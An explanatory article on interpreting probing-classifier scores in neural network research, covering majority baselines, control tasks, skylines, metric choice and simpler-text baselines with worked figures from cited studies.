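# Baselines, control tasks and skylines in probing experiments, and why a performance shortfall is hard to interpret

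## What a probing experiment measures and why its score needs a comparison

A probing experiment tests what information a neural network's internal states contain. The network turns its input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it produces an output. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning in advance. To learn whether they contain information a person can name, such as whether a word is a noun or a statement is true, a researcher trains a separate, much smaller program, called a probe, to predict that information from the numbers alone. The probe is a classifier, meaning that it picks one label from a fixed list.

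Probing developed in research on language. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors, and gives the opacity of neural networks as its main motive. Researchers had previously judged a network's internal states by using them as input to a larger task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, and measuring performance. Good performance shows that the vectors are useful, but not which information makes them useful. Probing for one simple property at a time promised a more specific answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes designed for use with Google's commercial language model.

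### The parts of the experiment

Every probing experiment starts from a network already trained for another purpose. Belinkov calls this network the original model, f, and the data it was trained on the original dataset, D_O. The model maps an input x to an output y. For example, it might read a text and output whether the sentiment is positive or negative. As f processes the text, each layer computes a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers, for every word or for the whole sentence. The vector at layer l, written f_l(x) in Belinkov's notation and often just h, is the representation under study. The experimenter freezes the weights of f, the numbers set by its training, so that they don't change during the experiment. Otherwise the network could learn the property being probed for during the experiment, and a good score would not be evidence of what it held before.

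The next component is a labelled probing dataset, D_P, which pairs inputs with the property z that the researcher wants to look for. A classic choice of property is part of speech, a word's grammatical category, such as noun, verb or adjective. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English sentences, with 45 categories that separate, for example, singular from plural nouns.

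Labels of this kind apply to word tokens, which are single occurrences of a word in a sentence, rather than to word types, which are the words themselves. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), "love" is a verb in "they love music" and a noun in "love is blind", so only the context determines which label a token gets. But many types nearly always carry the same label, which gives a probe a shortcut. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, it could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without learning anything about the role the word plays in its sentence.

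The probe g predicts the property from the representation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector for each label, then predicts the label with the highest total. In Hewitt and Liang's notation, it computes softmax(Ah + b), where A is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. A probe with one hidden layer, the smallest kind of multilayer perceptron (MLP), computes softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This extra step lets the probe detect combinations of numbers that no weighted sum could.

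A hidden layer also gives the probe far more capacity to learn the task itself. On a representation of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe for 45 labels has about 45,000 weights. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, Hewitt and Liang's default, has more than a million. When the property belongs to a whole text and the network supplies one vector per token, the probe also needs a way to pool the vectors. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* applies the same weights at every token and averages the results.

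Training adjusts only the probe's weights, until its predictions fit the labels in one part of D_P. The experimenter then runs the probe on a part of D_P held out from training and measures accuracy, the percentage of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. Belinkov writes the result as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). It depends on the probe g, the network f, the data D_O that trained the network and the data D_P that trained the probe, and a change in any of them can change the score.

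### Is 87.8 high or low?

Suppose the experiment gives a score of 87.8%. Belinkov asks whether that is high or low, but the score alone doesn't settle this. If 87.8% of the words in the test data were nouns, a program that always answered "noun" would get the same score. If one label in eight were wrong, a method that always gave the true answer would score 87.5%, so 87.8% would be about the best result one could expect. Belinkov therefore compares the score with baselines below it, which are the scores of methods with less information or less training, and skylines above it, which are meant to estimate how well any method could do. The review advises researchers to report both.

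Even scores from a single study need to be compared with a baseline. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged the vectors of the words in a sentence and tested what a classifier could recover from the average. The classifier chose the correct one of eight length bands up to 65% of the time, and correctly identified which of two words came first 70% of the time. Guessing gets about 20% on length and 50% on word order, so the length score is about 45 points above guessing, while the word-order score is 20 points above it despite being the higher score.

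Much early work nevertheless drew conclusions directly from the scores. *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (Shi, Padhi and Knight, 2016) reported which kinds of syntax a translation network had learned and which were missing. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) took a classifier's success in predicting tense to mean that the network was "storing readable tense information". Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not in a useful way, given how people are likely to use the vector. Belinkov collects statements like these and notes that their key words (quality, readability, usability) often lack a precise definition.

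One of these early studies also shows how a low score can be informative. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, wrote that low accuracy suggests the information "is not represented in the hidden state". They had trained a small network to read sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)) one symbol at a time, and wanted to know whether it worked out each bracket separately and stored the result or kept a running total. So they trained linear probes to predict the intermediate values that each strategy would require. On long sums, the probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket method. This is decent evidence that the network does something closer to keeping a running total. The 0.52 would have been much harder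 to interpret without the 0.95 to compare it with, which came from the same network, type of probe and set of sums.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang ask whether they show that the representation encodes linguistic structure or just that the probe has learned the task. They point out that if a representation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Barez and colleagues treat high accuracy as a sign that the information is present, but this leaves open whether the network uses it. They also list concluding "not encoded" from a low score among the inappropriate uses of probing. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, cites Belinkov's review for the consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared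 control.

Researchers don't use controls consistently. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) says that the older probing literature was disciplined about controls, but that its own subfield, which reads properties off single directions in a network's vector space, is not. Some papers still report accuracy without a comparison. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier using layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and concludes that the model's early to middle layers compute whether a statement is true. That may well be right, but a reader would still want to know what a classifier would score on the same statements if it saw only which words occur in them.

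### Subject number in Conneau and colleagues' experiment

Conneau and colleagues studied networks that are small and old by present standards, but they report several kinds of reference score side by side. A single column of their results shows how much the interpretation of a probe's score depends on which reference score it is compared with.

They built ten tasks to probe sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole sentence. Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence, namely its length, in six bands, and which one of 1,000 chosen words it contains. Three concern grammar and test whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, how deep the sentence's grammatical tree is, and what sequence of phrases is at the top of that tree. The other five, which they class as semantic, test for the tense of the main verb, whether the subject of the main clause is singular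 or plural, whether its object is singular or plural, whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another word, and whether two joined clauses have been swapped.

For each task they drew 100,000 training sentences from a corpus of books, plus 10,000 for tuning the probe and 10,000 for testing it. They describe all the sets as balanced, with equally many examples of each label, but this does not quite fit their scores for always guessing the most frequent label. Those scores are 20.0% on the six length bands and 17.9% on the eight tree depths, where balanced sets would give 16.7% and 12.5%. For subject number, which has two labels, the score is 50.0%, as a balanced set would give.

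The study covers three designs of encoder, the network that turns a sentence into its vector. Conneau and colleagues trained each design on seven tasks, including translation from English into French, German and Finnish, and also tested each one untrained, with random weights. One design, BiLSTM-max, reads the sentence word by word in both directions, updating an internal state as it goes, and then keeps the largest value that each position of that state reached anywhere in the sentence. All the encoders used the same pretrained fastText word vectors, which stayed fixed during training. The untrained encoder is therefore random only in how it combines the word vectors, which already contain a good deal of information. The main probe had a hidden layer of at most 200 units, and an appendix repeats the tests with a linear probe.

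| Subject number, accuracy in % | Probe with hidden layer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most frequent label | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of the fastText word vectors | 82.1 | 81.9 |
| BiLSTM-max, random weights | 85.8 | 84.6 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on English–French translation | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| Human-validated upper bound | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The probe's score of 90.3 on the translation encoder is 40.3 points above guessing but only 8.2 points above a plain average of word vectors, which has no access to word order. The trained encoder's lead over the same encoder with random weights is 4.5 points, or 450 of the 10,000 test sentences, so a probe can achieve most of the gain over guessing with an encoder that has had no training. The score is also 2.3 points above the supposed upper bound. This is possible because the bound is the share of automatically produced labels that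 a linguist judged correct in a sample, while the probe's score measures agreement with those labels, including the incorrect ones.

The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. Conneau and colleagues also trained BiLSTM-max on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That encoder scores 80.7 on subject number, 30.7 points above guessing, and a study with no other reference would report that it, too, captures the number of the subject. But it scores 1.4 points below the averaged word vectors and 5.1 below the encoder with random weights. Training on inference made subject number harder for this probe to recover, though the information may still be there. With the linear probe, the three encoders keep their order, but the translation encoder's lead over random weights drops to 3.5 points and its lead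 over the bound to 0.1.

Similar gaps appear with recent language models. Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, gave three such models series of measurements, for example from motion sensors, and trained linear probes to recognise what each series recorded. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The probes averaged between .611 and .672, while asking the models in words produced only .150 to .261. The lowest probe average is .416 above the score for always choosing the most frequent class (.195), but only .028 above that of a probe on a model with random weights (.583), and it is .180 below that of the best system built for such data (.791). Schumacher and colleagues call the random-weight probe a strong baseline and question how much semantic understanding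 a competitive score requires.

The comparison a study needs depends on its claim. To claim that the probe has found more than the label frequencies, researchers must show that it beats the majority baseline, the score from always guessing the most common label. To claim that the network adds something to a simpler encoding of the same text, such as word counts or averaged word vectors, they need to compare the probe's score with that of a probe on the simpler encoding. To claim that training made the property easier to recover, they need to compare it with the score of a probe on the same network with random weights.

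A different comparison is needed to find out how much the probe could have learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks for this, in which every word type receives a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing. The column from 2018 includes no control task. Control tasks appeared a year later, and Belinkov finds it unclear how to extend them from words to whole sentences. Conneau and colleagues did ensure that no noun carrying the label occurred in both the training and the test sentences, which prevents the simplest kind of memorizing. Finally, judging how close a representation comes to the attainable maximum requires a skyline. Belinkov lists three sources for one: an estimate of human performance, the best result in the literature, or a dedicated model trained to predict the property directly from the text.

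## Majority baselines and what label frequencies alone achieve

The majority baseline is the score from always predicting the most common label in the training data. It uses neither the representation nor the input. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to separate honest statements from deceptive ones, and nine in ten statements are honest in both the training data and the 200-statement test set. A program that always answers "honest" is right on 180 of the 200 test statements, so it reaches 90% accuracy without detecting any of the deceptive ones.

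### How the metric and the class balance change the baseline

The same program scores much worse on other metrics. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on each label, here 100% on honest statements and 0% on deceptive ones, so it is 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A program that gives every statement the same score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, is about 0.47.

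The choice of metric can also reverse the conclusion. A probe that correctly classifies 80% of the honest statements (144 of 180) and 80% of the deceptive ones (16 of 20) has an accuracy of 80%, ten points below the majority baseline of 90%. Its balanced accuracy is also 80%, but that is thirty points above the baseline of 50%. The probe clearly separates the two classes better than chance, but it falls short on accuracy because its 36 false alarms outnumber the 16 deceptive statements it catches.

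Skewed labels are common. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied conversations in which only about 13% of the moments call for an assistant to speak, so always predicting "stay silent" would be right about 87% of the time. They found raw probe accuracy misleading under this imbalance and reported AUROC. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained probes to predict how many brackets are open at each point in Python code. Most code is shallowly nested, and a probe on the input layer of one small language model already reached 85.9%. Accuracy and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55 on this task.

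The majority baseline can vary a good deal even within one study. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to the small language model Qwen3-1.7B and trained linear probes on its internal state just before the first token of each answer. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training data are supposed to end.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy, % | Majority baseline, % | Margin, points |
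|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the question is about events after the cutoff | 98.2 | 62.2 | 36.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 89.4 | 73.2 | 16.2 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff questions | 87.0 | 62.6 | 24.4 |
| Correct or not, pre-cutoff questions | 84.8 | 52.7 | 32.1 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 82.4 | 70.0 | 12.4 |
| Correct or not, obscure pre-cutoff questions | 80.5 | 66.7 | 13.8 |

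The probe that separates refusals from wrong answers has the second-highest accuracy but only the fourth-largest margin over its baseline. The probe for correct answers on pre-cutoff questions scores 4.6 points lower but has twice the margin. Margins can also mislead, because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement. The refusal probe gained 16.2 of the 26.8 points available, or 60%, and the pre-cutoff probe gained 32.1 of 47.3, or 68%, so the two are closer than their margins suggest. Kazei also gives the refusal probe's balanced accuracy (0.874) and AUROC (0.944), which rule out that it mostly predicts "wrong" by default.

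Another option is to balance the data. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of how language models invent references, discards examples of the more common label until each training and test set has equal numbers of both. The majority baseline is then 50%, so predicting the majority cannot inflate accuracy. However, balancing discards data. Matching Kazei's 402 wrong answers to the 147 refusals leaves 294 of 549 items. To reduce this problem in one set of experiments, Kazei draws 30 random balanced subsamples and reports the spread of results.

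A balanced test set is suitable for testing whether a representation carries the information, but not for estimating how well a detector would work where deception is rare. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive statements, four in five of the statements flagged by the 80% probe above would be deceptive. If only 20 of 200 statements were deceptive, the probe would flag 52, and only 16 of those (31%) would be deceptive.

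### A separate majority for each word

For properties of words, the majority baseline is usually far too easy to beat. Singular noun, the most common of the 45 part-of-speech labels in the Penn Treebank, covers only about one word in seven. A per-word majority baseline, which gives each word its most frequent label in the training data, can do much better. If "love" occurs there 60 times as a noun and 40 times as a verb, this baseline labels every "love" as a noun.

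It also needs a rule for words it has no record of. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, gave unknown words the most frequent label overall. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, replaced every word outside a vocabulary of 50,000 with a single "unknown" token, which has a most frequent label of its own. The rule matters more in some languages than others, since 2.1% of English words were out of vocabulary in the test data that Belinkov and colleagues used for tagging word forms, compared with 6.6% of Russian words.

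Zhang and Bowman computed the baseline for part-of-speech tagging and for CCG (combinatory categorial grammar) supertagging. In supertagging, a word's label describes how it combines with the words around it. The label for a transitive verb, for example, specifies a noun phrase on each side. There are 1,327 labels, and the right one depends heavily on the sentence. Zhang and Bowman also trained the probe on different amounts of the labelled data. The table compares the baseline with the best probe on a language model they trained on 63 million sentences to predict words from the text before or after them.

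| Accuracy in % | 1% of the labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, per-word majority | 81.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, probe on the language model | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| CCG supertags, per-word majority | 62.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| CCG supertags, probe on the language model | 83.9 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

Labelling each word with its most common part of speech, without using any grammar, is correct nine times in ten, so a probe score of 90% on this task is unremarkable. This baseline rises with more labelled data because more of the test words have appeared in training and the counts give a more reliable estimate of each word's most common label. It can't reach 100% with any amount of data because many words take different labels in different sentences.

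The baseline changes with the amount of labelled data, so a researcher has to compute it from the same data that trained the probe. A supertagging score of 70% would be 7.7 points above the baseline with 1% of the labels and 1.6 points below it with all of them. The baseline also affects how to interpret gains in the probe's accuracy. The probe's supertagging accuracy rose by 9.2 points between the smallest and the largest training set, but its margin over the baseline hardly changed (21.6, 21.8 and 21.5 points). The margin for part-of-speech tagging fell from 13.0 points to 7.0 as accuracy rose.

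A probe that beats this baseline must have used more than a record of which labels each word had in training. When labels are plentiful, the extra information is mostly context. Zhang and Bowman checked this by training classifiers on each network's word embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before it processes the sentence. With all the labels, these classifiers came within about a point of the per-word majority, whichever network supplied the embeddings. They could use only the word's identity, which the per-word majority already uses about as well as anything can.

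This inference is weaker when the probe is trained on few labels. With 1% of the data, a classifier on the word embeddings of the language model in the table reached 89.7% on part of speech, 7.9 points above the per-word majority, even though it had no access to context. This is probably because the language model's training gives similar vectors to words that behave alike, so the classifier, unlike a lookup table, can label words missing from its training data by their resemblance to others. A probe that beats the per-word majority after training on a few hundred sentences may therefore have found only information about individual words.

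Beating this baseline also does not show that the network learned the property during training. Zhang and Bowman's encoders with random weights beat it too when the probe was trained on all the labels, because they pass on information about neighbouring words that a probe can memorize.

### Majorities conditioned on other variables

The word is only one variable that a label may depend on. For any variable c, such as the position in a sequence or the source of a document, the program can learn the commonest label for each value of c and predict that. Its expected accuracy is

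Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c),

where P(c) is the share of examples with that value and P(y | c) is the frequency of label y among them. This is never lower than the global majority for the same data, since choosing the best label separately for each value can't do worse than using one label throughout. In practice there is a limit to how finely one can divide the data. If every value of c occurs once, the table is perfect on the training data and useless on anything else. Belinkov and colleagues met this problem with a task about the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb. Their baseline predicts the commonest relation for that pair of words, and if the pair never occurred in training, it falls back on one word of the pair, the modifier.

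Jiang gives a case in which position matters. Jiang trains small networks on three artificial tasks and probes them for the correct answer at each point in a sequence. In the parity task, the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the Dyck task, it is the number of open brackets, from 0 to 10. In the S₃ task, it is which of six possible arrangements three objects are in after a series of swaps and rotations.

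| Task | Guessing uniformly | Majority at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | .5000 | .5000 |
| Dyck | .0909 | .2423 |
| S₃ | .1667 | .1771 |

Position doesn't help predict parity, because the ones and zeros are random. It helps a good deal with bracket depth, because the depth is always 1 after the first bracket, always even after an even number of brackets, and always 0 at the end. In S₃ only the first few positions help, since one move from the start can lead to only two of the six arrangements. Jiang confirmed the figures by training probes on labels shuffled between sequences, which preserves the labels' link with position and breaks every other link. Those probes scored within about .002 of the position baseline on all three tasks.

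The difference matters when a researcher rescales scores against chance. In one appendix, Jiang converts accuracy a to (a − c)/(1 − c), where c is uniform chance, so 0 is meant to indicate no information and 1 a perfect score. On the bracket task, a probe that had learned only the position would score .17 on this scale. Jiang's networks all score above .7 on that task, so the conclusions stand, but a researcher could easily mistake a score of .17 from a weaker network for a faint trace of bracket counting.

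A researcher can also choose test items so that guessing the conditional majority does no better than chance. In a second experiment on brackets, Jiang probed for the type of the innermost open bracket. A probe given only the counts of each symbol so far scored .7547. Jiang then built a test set from items matched on those counts and on the last four symbols, with both answers equally common in each matched group. The count probe scored exactly .500 on that set, and any higher score had to come from information other than the counts and the last four symbols.

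When a probe predicts an upcoming token, the corresponding baseline is a unigram model, which uses overall token frequencies and ignores context. Ma and Rui (2026) used one in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of whether language models plan ahead. They trained linear probes on a model's internal state at one point in ordinary text to predict the token the model would produce a given number of places later. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight places ahead the probes did no better than the unigram model at any layer of the three models tested. Always guessing the same five very common tokens would have scored as well, but without that comparison the probes' score would have looked like a small amount of foresight.

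Ma and Rui take this as evidence that plans for distant tokens are not a general feature of these states. The evidence is fairly good, but the probes trained on 1,000 text sequences and had to choose among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so they could have missed a weak signal about rarer tokens. In rhyming couplets, where the rhyme word comes eight tokens after the line break on average, probes at the line break did far better. Token frequencies could also confound this result, since some rhyme words are more common than others. But the probes at the line break also beat probes at later positions that had to predict the same rhyme words, and frequencies can't explain that gap.

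### Scores at or below the majority

A score that fails to beat the majority baseline invites the conclusion that the representation lacks the property. Several other things can produce it.

Sampling error is the simplest explanation. Suppose a probe gets 88% on the 200 statements from the start of this section, two points below the baseline. An approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p measured on n items is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). Here the square root is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 0.023, so the interval runs from 83.5% to 92.5% and includes the baseline. With 10,000 test statements, it would run from 87.4% to 88.6% and exclude the baseline. Ma and Rui use the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples and extreme scores, and gives 82.8% to 91.8% here. Their own intervals extend about half a point either side of the score for ordinary text, with about 21,000 test tokens,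 and are much wider for the 200 test couplets.

The items on which the probe and the baseline disagree can reveal information that the accuracy comparison hides. Suppose the probe flags 20 statements as deceptive, 8 of them correctly. It gains 8 items over the baseline and loses 12, and a fair coin would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time. But 20 flags placed at random would have caught only about 2 deceptive statements, so the probe has found some information about deception. The accuracy comparison can also make a probe look better than it is. Kazei points out that taking the best of 29 layers raises a probe's expected margin even when there is no signal, so a score slightly above the baseline may be due to chance.

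A second cause is a change in label frequencies between training and test. If 60% of the training statements are honest but only 40% of the test statements are, always answering "honest" scores 40%, while a researcher who takes the most common label from the test set will report a baseline of 60%. Kazei used the test-set majority when testing probes for correct answers on a new set of questions without retraining. For two of the three models, the transferred probes scored below it on average. Kazei concludes that the probe for one of them, Gemma 2 2B, had picked up patterns specific to each question set. That may be so, but the test-set majority is hard to beat for a probe trained on other label frequencies, and a misplaced threshold could explain part of the drop. AUROC would help to separate these explanations because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Mendi and Bent studied a fine-tuned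 language model rather than a probe, and found that macro-F1 fell while AUROC stayed essentially the same when the training data contained more moments for speaking than real use did.

Researchers can also deliberately lower a probe's accuracy by weighting the classes. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), which trains probes to predict which sources a question needs, weights each example inversely to the frequency of its label. If n of N training examples have the label, each of those gets a weight of N/(2n), and each of the others gets N/(2(N − n)). With 100 deceptive statements in 1,000, the weights are 5 for a deceptive statement and 0.56 for an honest one, so missing a deceptive statement counts nine times as much in training as a false alarm. The probe will raise many more false alarms, and its accuracy may well drop below 90%. *Probe, Don't Prompt* reports macro-F1, which gives rare sources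 the same weight as common ones. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), similarly weighted probes found many of the cells of two rare types, but most of their detections were false, with F1 scores between 0.175 and 0.465.

Finally, the way a dataset is split can push the majority baseline below chance. For example, with 50 honest and 50 deceptive statements, a researcher might test on each statement after training on the other 99. When the test statement is honest, the training data contain 49 honest and 50 deceptive statements, so the majority answer is "deceptive". The reverse holds for deceptive test statements, so the majority baseline scores 0%. A probe with no useful information will tend to err in the same direction. Splits that keep the label proportions equal in every part, such as the five stratified folds in Kazei's study, avoid this problem.

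## Probing simpler representations of the same text

Majority baselines use label frequencies and at most one other fact about each example, such as the word or its position. A harder test is to train a classifier on a simpler encoding of the same text, keeping the labels and the split into training and test data fixed and the classifier as similar as possible. If the probe on the network's representation scores higher, that representation makes the property easier to predict than the simpler encoding does. Any further conclusion depends on what the simpler encoding leaves out.

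### Sentence length and word counts

The simplest encoding is a single number, and for each of their ten tasks, Conneau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on sentence length alone. It scored 56.5% on tense, where guessing gets 50.0%, and 18.1% on the depth of the grammatical tree, where always choosing the most common depth gets 17.9%. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, but they had sampled the sentences to break this link. The 18.1% suggests they succeeded, so a probe that predicts depth well is probably using something other than length.

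Word counts contain much more information. The usual version, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), ignores word order and gives each word a number that rises with how often it occurs in the text and falls with how many other texts contain it. Conneau and colleagues used these numbers to train a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. It scored 77.7% on tense and 68.9% on subject number, although no verb or noun that carried the label occurred in both the training and the test sentences. The classifier could still use the other words in the sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the sentence's most common tense, and the strongest cues for the past were other past-tense verbs, such as "sensed" and "announced".

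A probe that beats a classifier trained on word counts has found something that the classifier could not learn from those counts. How much this result shows depends on how good the classifier was. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) compares 46 linguistic measurements with TF-IDF scores for only 46 words, so that both sets have the same number of features. The measurements predict better, but according to the paper, this doesn't show that lexical information is unimportant, because the vocabulary is so small.

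Kazei used four stronger text baselines for the Qwen3-1.7B probes from the previous section. The first used TF-IDF, and the second used numeric features of the question. The third added the question's subject area to those features, and the fourth also added how hard the annotator expected the question to be. The table shows each probe's margin over the majority baseline and over the best of these four. For the first row, Kazei left out expected difficulty because it would have revealed the label.

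| What the probe predicts | Margin over majority, points | Margin over best text baseline, points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the question is about events after the cutoff | 36.0 | 3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 16.2 | 7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff questions | 24.4 | 9.6 |
| Correct or not, pre-cutoff questions | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Correct or not, obscure pre-cutoff questions | 13.8 | −2.5 |

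Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, so text features alone identify these questions about 95% of the time. The margins for correct answers are no larger than the variation in accuracy between test folds, which is 3 to 6 points for those probes. For the refusal probes, that variation is only about 2 points, and their margins are roughly four times as large. The test for correct answers is severe because expected difficulty is a human judgement that can't be inferred from the words. But expected difficulty is the same for all the obscure questions, and the probe still fails to beat the text on those. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is a decision the model makes, so its internal state must encode that decision at some point, whereas correctness is a relation between the answer and the world that the model need not represent.

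A small margin over a text baseline doesn't show that the information is missing. On another model, Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's refusal probe beat the text baseline by only 2.2 points. That model refuses 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it fails to answer correctly, so the year in the question nearly determines whether it will refuse, and any probe can add little to what the text already predicts.

### Word vectors and the network's input layer

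A classifier on TF-IDF scores treats "announced" and "declared" as unrelated, while one on pretrained word vectors can use their similarity. In the subject number column discussed earlier, averaged word vectors reached 82.1%, about 13 points more than word counts. A gain over averaged vectors therefore rules out more explanations than a gain over counts, including that the network merely encodes which words are similar.

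When the property belongs to a word or phrase, the closest equivalent is the network's input layer, where each word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) used this lexical baseline for several networks, including ELMo. ELMo is a language model that builds a vector for each word from its characters, then passes the vectors through two layers that combine them with context. For each example, the probe received only the vectors of the words in one or two marked spans, such as a verb and a phrase related to it, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from those vectors. The baseline probe had the same design but received only the vectors from the input layer.

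| Task | Input layer, F1 | Full ELMo, F1 | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Core roles, such as who did what to whom | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 72% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
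| Properties of participants, such as awareness | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |

F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100 here, and some gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the columns because of rounding. The gain of 6.3 points on part of speech removes a larger share of the baseline's errors than the gain of 15.4 on phrase types. Tenney and colleagues conclude that context helps mostly with syntax and less with meaning. The last row seems to be an exception, but the baseline achieved more than 70% of ELMo's gain on that task when they gave it a record of which words occur in the sentence. Many of the relations are easy to guess from a single word, such as "caused".

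Comparing each network with its own baseline also changes how the networks compare. ELMo's average score was 6.3 points above that of CoVe, a network trained to translate English into German. But ELMo gained 9.1 points over its own input layer, and CoVe gained 9.0 over the word vectors it starts from. Most of ELMo's lead was already present in its vectors for individual words, so the raw scores exaggerate how much better it handles context. The nearly equal gains somewhat understate its advantage, because ELMo started from a higher baseline and had less room to improve.

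### Windows of neighbouring words

A gain over the input layer shows that context helped, but the useful context may be just the next word. To test this, Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline probe an extra layer that combined each word's input vector with those of its neighbours. With one word on each side, the probe closed 72% of the gap between the input layer and the full network, averaged over tasks. With two words on each side, it closed 79%, and on phrase types it matched ELMo. The remaining gaps were larger on tasks such as deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

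A probe's improvement over a window baseline is evidence of longer-range information. When Tenney and colleagues sorted pairs of grammatically related words by distance, the window probes did well on close pairs but their scores fell rapidly with distance, while the score of the probe on full ELMo dropped only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight tokens apart. However, the comparison does not hold everything else fixed, because the window probe has to learn from the labelled data how to combine neighbouring words, whereas ELMo had already learned this from a large amount of unlabelled text.

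Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, generalised this concern. Researchers often assume that a probe given only one word's vector can't use information about the surrounding words, so if it predicts a syntactic label, the network must have encoded the syntax. To test how much context a vector contains, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict a word's neighbours, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using that word's vector from BERT, a 12-layer language model trained to fill in missing words. At the best layer for each position, the probes predicted the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. At the input layer, accuracy was only 6% to 12%.

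A probe could therefore learn to predict syntactic labels from the identities of nearby words, much as a tagger trained from scratch would. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that a study should reject it before claiming to have found linguistic structure. Beating a baseline without context isn't enough to reject it, because the neighbours' identities would help a probe do that even if the network had encoded no syntax.

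They conclude that none of the four types of baseline they review can reject the hypothesis. Window baselines, which aren't among the four, come closer because they give the probe the neighbouring words directly. On average, Tenney and colleagues' wider window left about a fifth of ELMo's gain unexplained. This is some evidence against the hypothesis for ELMo, but an even wider window or more labelled data might have explained more of the gain.

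Baselines without context can also be too strong when labels are scarce. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words, using BERT's input layer and its sixth layer. The input layer gave higher accuracy with up to 1,024 training examples, but the sixth layer overtook it with more. They suspect that the input layer makes it easier to memorize simple cues, such as the fact that "the" is a determiner. A researcher with 500 labelled examples might therefore conclude that context adds nothing.

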